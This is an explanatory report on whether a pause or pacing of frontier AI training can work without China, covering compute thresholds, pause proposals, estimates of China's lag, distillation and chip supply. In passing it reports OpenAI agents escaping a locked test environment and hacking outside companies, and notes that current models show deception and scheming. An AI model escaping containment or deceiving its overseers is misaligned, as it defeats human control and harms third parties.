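# Whether a pause on training frontier AI models can work without China

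## What a pause would stop, and what it would mean for it to work

A pause on frontier AI training is a proposed halt to training AI models above a stated level of computing power or capability, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build the leading ones, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that China's best models trail them by "several months or more." Researchers and campaigners have proposed pauses since 2023, and by 2026 members of Congress had written them into bills. Opponents usually object that China would carry on and take the lead. The strength of that objection depends on who would have to stop and what the pause is supposed to achieve.

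### Training and compute

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, split into small pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and code. A later stage of training rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. A pause on training would not affect inference, which means running the finished model for users without changing its parameters.

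Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Making the prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and working out the correction takes roughly four. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is also the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its parameter or token counts. A chip doing 10^15 operations per second would need about 630 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need a little over three weeks.

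Those figures are why people who draft a pause tend to choose a compute limit. Ten thousand specialized chips take up a building and use a great deal of electricity. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, while nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that most researchers regard total training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likewise calls compute "the most important ingredient" in a frontier model.

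However, compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 starts with a compute threshold but provides for a later move to capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A capability threshold targets dangerous abilities directly, but it needs tests that can find them in time.

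### The proposals since 2023

The first prominent call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" or, failing that, for governments to impose a moratorium. They did not name any country or say what the willing labs should do if one key actor refused.

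So on its face this was a joint pause, but it had no mechanism for getting all parties to take part. In FAQs published nine days later, the institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which suggests it could have accepted a one-sided pause of that length.

No leading lab stopped. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that counts such models, had found over 30 at roughly GPT-4's scale. If Chinese developers trail the American frontier of 2026 by months, they must also have passed GPT-4 in capability, though some may have needed less compute because of newer methods. The old limit therefore makes little sense as a ceiling today. The institute had exempted systems already on the market, so a literal revival would forbid new training runs at a level the industry passed long ago while stronger models stayed in use. A stricter version would have to withdraw those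 models. In Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as The Decoder describes it, reaching 10^25 FLOP (half the estimate for GPT-4) only triggers legal duties, and only for developers that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

The next big statement did not mention compute. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a text whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement has gathered 134,015 signatures. It is one sentence long and names no country, enforcer or date, so signatories can interpret what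 it means for China as they like. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, took it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's announcement that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Employees of the AI companies were more explicit in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement with 1,386 signatories from the frontier labs. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), hacked into at least two outside companies. The signatories expect that AI may soon automate AI research and advance beyond human control. They say each company and each country is under pressure not to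 slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of all frontier AI development.

"Pacing" means slowing frontier development by rules or limits without halting it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the means to slow down in case it ever becomes necessary, but are not asking for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction made so many signatures possible. It also allowed people who doubt pacing to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.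 Of all the texts since 2023, this letter most clearly depends on other states. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the United States and China would be enough to start with. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, has since turned the request into a recommendation that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed that statement and then wrote two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that year were too weak to deceive or scheme coherently, so researchers could not have used the time to study those risks. Current models do show these behaviors, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

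Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in that order. Only the third involves China, so the second would be a one-sided slowdown if it came before the third, though Amodei doesn't call it that.

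Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier in general. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help make the next one. Amodei also said that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waits were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell a model's future dangers from tests, so approving models one by one could end up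 giving official endorsement to continued risk.

Two bills in Congress go further than Amodei does. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. In Common Dreams' summary of the bill, neither the start nor the end of the pause depends on any other country. Sanders also has a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data center construction. It would limit the future supply of compute, but companies could keep training in their existing data centers. An act of Congress binds builders in the United States, so the moratorium would be unilateral, even if diplomacy accompanied it.

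Neither bill is close to becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes AI legislation as largely stalled under a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but the president has dismissed calls for regulation.

### The objection, and the reply to it

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist any emergency moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, according to the transcript in ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Johnson wanted the heads of the AI companies to meet privately, preferably at the White House, to find the right balance. President Trump told reporters in Ireland the same day that the United States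 was leading China and that he meant to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins."

This argument combines three claims, that China would not stop, that it would take the lead if given the chance, and that this would be worse than whatever the pause prevents. Johnson asserted the first two. Trump's remark is a version of the third, in which the race has a finish line and second place is worth nothing.

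Amodei holds the third claim for a different reason, which is the kind of government that would win. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In his November essay he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet he accepts some one-sided slowing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads him as thinking the American lead is big enough that the United States can give up a little of it for reasonable precautions. He would protect that lead with chip export controls. So he and Johnson agree about China but disagree about whether to slow down.

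Advocates of a pause mostly answer that they never asked for a unilateral one. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes negotiating a mutual, verifiable pause with China. The opponent objects that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause, and repeats the objection even after the supporter explains again. Under the supporter's plan, both countries would build monitoring systems in advance, agree on a red line that triggers the pause and green lines for ending it, and keep existing chatbots running throughout. Alexander also quotes real advocates. The activist group Pause AI wants a treaty that China must sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that the aim is to have enough major powers willing to stop that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, who spoke at recent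 protests, wants company leaders, and then the United States and China, to each pledge to pause if the others do.

Alexander is right about the people he quotes, and his description also fits the employees' statement of July 2026. His claim that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" fits the two bills less well. His reply also mostly changes the question rather than settling it, because a joint pause requires China to agree and then comply, and Alexander's supporter admits that neither is certain. Someone who favors a joint pause still has to decide what the United States should do during the talks, or if they fail.

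Thezvi points out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is an argument against a pause without China, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely, would apply equally to a joint pause.

### Three tests of success

People who argue about whether a pause "works" often have different results in mind. Three of them need separate names.

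- **Delay.** Dangerous capability arrives later than it otherwise would have, anywhere in the world. What counts is the first developer to get there, in whatever country.
- **Lead.** The state that paused is still ahead when the pause ends. The lead is the number of months by which the leading country reaches a given capability earlier than the next.
- **Total risk.** The overall chance of catastrophe falls, counting every developer and every route to disaster: loss of control, misuse, war between the rivals, and what a winner might do with its power.

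Suppose that without a pause, American developers would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028 and Chinese developers would reach it eight months later, in September. The United States pauses alone for twelve months, and China keeps to its own timetable, though in practice it might not. American developers now reach the capability in January 2029. The pause passes the test of delay, because the capability first appears eight months later than it would have, but it fails the test of lead, because China gets there four months before the United States.

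In general, if the lead is *g* months and a one-sided pause lasts *p* months, the delay is the smaller of the two, and the remaining lead is *g* − *p*. In the example, the last four months of the pause added no delay. A six-month pause would have caused a six-month delay and left the Americans two months ahead.

Neither result is enough to determine total risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Americans would have run a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by getting there first in January, and that the Chinese developers, with weaker safeguards, would run a 15 percent chance. The eight months gained would then have to cut the Chinese risk by a third, through better safety methods that China actually adopts, just to match the original 10 percent. If the two percentages were swapped, the same pause would lower the risk as soon as the United States lost its lead.

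The Future of Life Institute's assurance that nobody could catch up in six months amounted to a claim that *g* was larger than six, which is no longer a safe claim when the lead is put at "several months or more". Johnson and Trump speak only of the lead. Amodei wants to keep the lead and also to delay by "an extra year or two", but a lead of several months is too short for that. On these simple assumptions, he can have both only if China joins the slowdown or something else slows China down too.

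## How far other countries are behind the leading American models

China's best models are closer to the leading American ones than any other country's. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put them four to ten months behind. The estimates differ partly because the gap changed over time, but more because people measured different things.

### Measurements of China's lag

The most widely used estimate is that Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months. It comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculated how long it had been since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model then available, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese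 model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months. In December 2025 it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a shorter lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. This gap approximates China's lag, since the leading American models are closed and almost all leading Chinese models are open. It is slightly inexact because it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own servers.

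Government testers have concentrated on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026. On short, narrow cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks over many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, as of October. An American-British government assessment put Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, about six months behind, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

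The smallest estimate in circulation comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Qi (2026) later cited the figure in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as proof that American anxiety about China is well founded. The figure seems to come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena score of 1,503 and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the lower score.

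That percentage means very little because, as with chess ratings, the zero point of Arena scores is arbitrary and only differences count. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version, about as often. Yet those two models are almost six points apart on Epoch's own index, and the gap is much larger on some benchmarks. So a model can nearly tie in votes and still be several months behind.

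### Why the estimates differ

Comparing models by public release date probably understates how far China is behind. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months before selling access, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, would therefore add about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The adjustment is a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check.

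The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of benchmark. Developers can train toward the questions in a public test, sometimes without meaning to. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions stay secret, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The analysis behind those figures, *How far behind are open models*, also considers whether private tests overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of the model.

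The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a long lag in private testing. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, near the level of GPT-5, although DeepSeek had compared V4 Pro with much newer American models. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the research firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap.

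The gap also depends on when it is measured, because new models arrive in bursts. AP's *As the world debates the risks of AI* reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but ninth by September, because American companies had released several stronger models. By late November, the best American model on that index scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months, though part of the drop came from new tests Artificial Analysis had added to the index.

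For models on the market in 2026, six to eight months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag, with perhaps two more months if one counts models that American companies keep in-house. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The catch-up time that matters in a pause is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability, which has to be forecast and may differ from the current lag.

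### How compute and copying might produce a lag of this size

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to explain the lag from compute. ChinaTalk sets out the estimate in three steps:

1. The top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
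3. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this number on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in doublings, since each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then worth two doublings. This fits the comparison in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which equates the benefit of distillation with giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. If *R* is the compute ratio and *D* is the number of months that distillation recovers, then

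lag = 3.25 × log₂(*R*) − *D*.

With *R* = 16 and *D* = 6.5, the lag comes to 6.5 months, about what people measure.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on *R*. Epoch AI uses a compute gap of about ten, which would produce a lead of just under 11 months and leave only about four for distillation to explain. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. That ratio of a little over five would produce a lead of under eight months, with almost nothing left for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio is better for this purpose because it compares the compute that the leading laboratories can use, while the Federal Reserve's numbers cover whole countries. Still, the 6.5-month figure depends on IFP's ratio of 16.

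IFP's method also assumes that a unit of compute is equally productive in both countries before any copying, and it uses results from distilling R1 into small models to estimate what happens at the frontier. Epoch examined similar evidence and found that the savings varied widely by test. Distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on one set of science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the savings are several-fold across a broad range of skills. That agrees with IFP's factor of four, but both estimates rely on the same R1 experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

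### The channels of fast following

Distillation is the form of fast following with the best public evidence. Fast following means advancing by using what the leader has already shown, published, sold or lost to theft. Toner (2026) describes distillation in her Senate testimony as prompting a model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. Developers also do this legitimately, for instance to make small versions of their own models.

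Distillation helps followers because of how frontier companies now train. These companies have nearly used up the text on the internet, so they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards correct answers. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half their compute on this and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Many of the model's attempts during this stage fail, so a follower who collects the successful answers gets much of the benefit without spending compute on the failures. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

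In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps by itself. In September Anthropic reported that over 180 million messages had gone to five Chinese companies in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these and targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

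Anthropic itself judged what to count as distillation, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. But if Anthropic's counts are right, the volumes are large enough to matter. Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

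Distillation cannot teach a small model everything a large one can do. On a hard mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert describes the benefits as very uneven. They can be huge for a skill that a laboratory has no training setup for, but to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a laboratory usually still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks distillation can close a gap but hardly ever lead to overtaking.

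Followers can also learn from published methods, and sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch doubts that this favors followers very much, since American companies read Chinese papers too. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would make further progress in that time.

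Companies behind the frontier can also catch up by buying training material. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest specialized datasets and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with an automatic check on the result). ChinaTalk reports that vendors often sell these more widely a few months later, at much lower prices. Resellers in a Chinese gray market also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Because of such channels, ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

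Theft would narrow the gap most abruptly. A country whose spies copied a model's parameters would have the model itself, so its lag behind that model would drop to almost nothing. The public estimates of China's lag do not account for such a theft, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much stolen research secrets have helped China so far.

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions between China and the United States. According to Epoch, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. That may be changing. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports, citing Stanford figures, that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has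 fallen by 89 percent since 2017, while China tries to bring Chinese-born researchers home.

### Do Chinese laboratories simply use compute better?

If Chinese companies get more out of each chip, copying explains less of their progress. DeepSeek invented a widely admired way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, which had similar results on some benchmarks. A shortage of chips also gives engineers a strong reason to look for savings and try risky ideas that a company with a far more expensive training run would avoid.

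Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts most of this but doubts that it amounts to an advantage. Finding efficient methods takes compute, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at scale, and AI companies spend most of their compute on such experiments. Some of the most valuable inventions also save more compute when the training run is larger, so they help the company with the most chips. Ho thinks this is why the biggest advances, including reasoning models and the transformer design behind nearly all language models, came from OpenAI and Google. He doesn't rule out a Chinese breakthrough. Comparing R1 with o1 is also weak evidence of superior efficiency, since DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked.

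The steadiness of the lag is harder to interpret. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models stay consistently a few months behind because each one follows a round of distillation. Ho's explanation is that the compute ratio hasn't changed much. Either cause would produce a steady lag, so the steadiness alone can't show how much China depends on American models.

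### China's chip supply

China makes few advanced AI chips. IFP estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million that the United States will produce, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei and estimated its output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

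Shortages of advanced chipmaking machines and fast memory limit Huawei's production of AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, and export rules stop it from selling them to China. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. Huawei's earlier output depended heavily on a single lapse, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it roughly 3 million chip dies through a Chinese proxy company. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim estimated that these dies were equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023.

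Chinese AI runs mostly on American-designed chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of the country's AI compute by the end of 2027. Some of these chips are legal imports. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, a strong Nvidia chip, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off to protect the domestic industry. Chinese companies then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits, and used them for AI.

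Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips, though nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI added up public allegations and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. The true figure could be lower, because few of these allegations have been tested in court, or higher, because successful smuggling may never have been reported. For 2024 alone, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

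Chinese companies' largest foreign source of computing power is rented chips. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but for years those companies could rent the same chips in data centers abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and bring it home. By late November 2026 Washington had tightened the rules on such rentals, and Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If that supply stays closed, the ratio of 16 should rise.

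### Other states

No other country has a developer at the frontier, except arguably Britain. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but an American company owns them.

Outside China, the French company Mistral comes closest to the leading American models. In May 2025 its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, level with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released six and a half months earlier. By then OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 and Alibaba's best model 139.4. These scores are a year and a half old, so Mistral may have gained or lost ground since. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates trained Falcon-40B in 2023 with about a ninetieth of GPT-4's compute. Falcon-40B scored 101.7, against 125.8 for GPT-4, which had come out two months earlier. That result is weak evidence of what the Emirates could build today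 with more money and chips.

The supply of advanced chips would limit any country trying to catch up with the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of advanced AI chips, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. The group expected these shares to change little through 2027. Some of the other countries, such as Malaysia, matter more as hosts for foreign developers than as developers themselves.

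But a state that wanted to keep training during a pause could start from another country's model instead of its own. Moonshot and Zhipu release the parameters of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for free, so a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi can download a model that is about six months behind the American frontier on cyber tasks and continue training it with whatever chips it has.

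## What happens when the leader stops and the follower does not

If the United States paused alone, its lead over China would probably shrink by less than a month for each month of the pause. A country that makes much of its progress by learning from American models will slow down when those models stop improving. How much China slowed would determine how long the United States could pause before China caught up. Here, a pause is short if it ends before China catches up and long if it continues afterward. Most arguments about pausing alone lead to different conclusions for short and long pauses.

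### How quickly the follower catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one leader and one follower on an index of AI capability. At 0, AI can automate machine learning engineering. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader stops at 0, and the follower starts slightly below 0. The model therefore describes a pause at a stage that AI may reach in the next few years, not a pause today.

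With Gan's numbers filled in, the follower's capability *B* grows at the rate

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*B* + *δ* × (*F* − *B*).

The first product is the follower's own research, and the second is what it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion.

- *F* is the leader's capability, frozen at 0 during the halt. The gap, *F* − *B*, starts at 0.0585.
- *t* is the number of months since the leader stopped.
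- *a* is the monthly speed of the follower's own research, 0.0016 for a follower at capability 0 on the first day.
- 2^(*t*/12) is the growth of its research capacity, which doubles every year. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research.
- 10^*B* reflects the help that AI gives to AI research, which makes progress ten times faster at 1 than at 0.
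- *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 0.1063. If the follower gets ahead, diffusion stops.

At the start, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 a month. Diffusion adds 0.1063 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062, which is 81 percent of the follower's progress. The catch-up time depends on how these two rates change afterward.

| Assumption | Months to close the gap |
|---|---|
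| The follower keeps its starting speed | 7.7 |
| Own research only, without growth | 41 |
| Diffusion fades, own research stays constant | 16 |
| Diffusion fades, own research grows (Gan's model) | 12 |

Even 7.7 months is longer than the six-month lag that Gan starts from, because the leader was speeding up when it made the same progress. In the full model, the follower closes about three-fifths of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the seventh month, its own research contributes more than diffusion does.

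The 12-month catch-up time is an unmeasured estimate. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the US lead at about four to eight months and says China would take "approximately a year to catch up" if the United States halted. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12 months from those judgments and solved for the values of *a* and *δ* that fit both, so the model can't confirm the 12 months. It does imply that diffusion must supply about 81 percent of the follower's progress if both judgments are right. This share is sensitive to the assumed lead. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

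The compute estimates suggest that 12 months may be too long. Gan's follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, a compute ratio of nearly 60 to 1. The Institute for Progress put the real ratio between American and Chinese laboratories at about 16 to 1. Gan also tried a follower that does twice as much of its own research, which would take about a fourteenth of the leader's compute, and it caught up in 9.1 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader caught up in 4.4 months. Nine to twelve months is therefore a fair range for the maximum length of a short pause, provided nobody steals the leader's models, which the equation doesn't account for.

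### Slowing down without stopping

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which means setting the speed of progress by how well security and institutions are keeping up. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, but expects governments to attempt it anyway once fast progress or repeated incidents frighten them.

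The follower equation supports his preference for slowing, up to a point. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v* and the follower's own research advances at a steady speed *a*, the gap approaches (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research therefore never loses its lead, however much the follower copies. A slower leader eventually loses it, unless it reaches the end of the scale first. In Gan's full model, a leader that normally puts half of its compute into capability research could cut that share to as little as about 0.86 percent and stay in front. At 0.5 percent, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

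At the minimum, the leader would stay in front but have no time left to react to a surprise, because the follower draws level just as the leader reaches the top of the scale, after 47 months. The minimum is so low only because Gan's follower does so little research of its own.

The AI Futures Project offers four ways for Washington to pace American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The government could instead set minimum shares of compute for certain uses, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. A third rule would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group prefers the fourth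 option, a cap on risk, though it admits this would be the hardest to run well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would require companies to stay below a limit, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The Institute for Progress would have the government wait until automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then give companies incentives to move compute and talent from that research into either spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

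ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Leicht and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with laying out how the United States might pace AI development. But it found that nobody had combined such plans with the estimates of China's dependence on American models. Its own December 2026 analysis considers two scenarios. In one, the government restricts what companies can use to develop AI, such as compute or the automation of AI research. In the other, companies build at full speed but delay each new model's release longer for safety tests.

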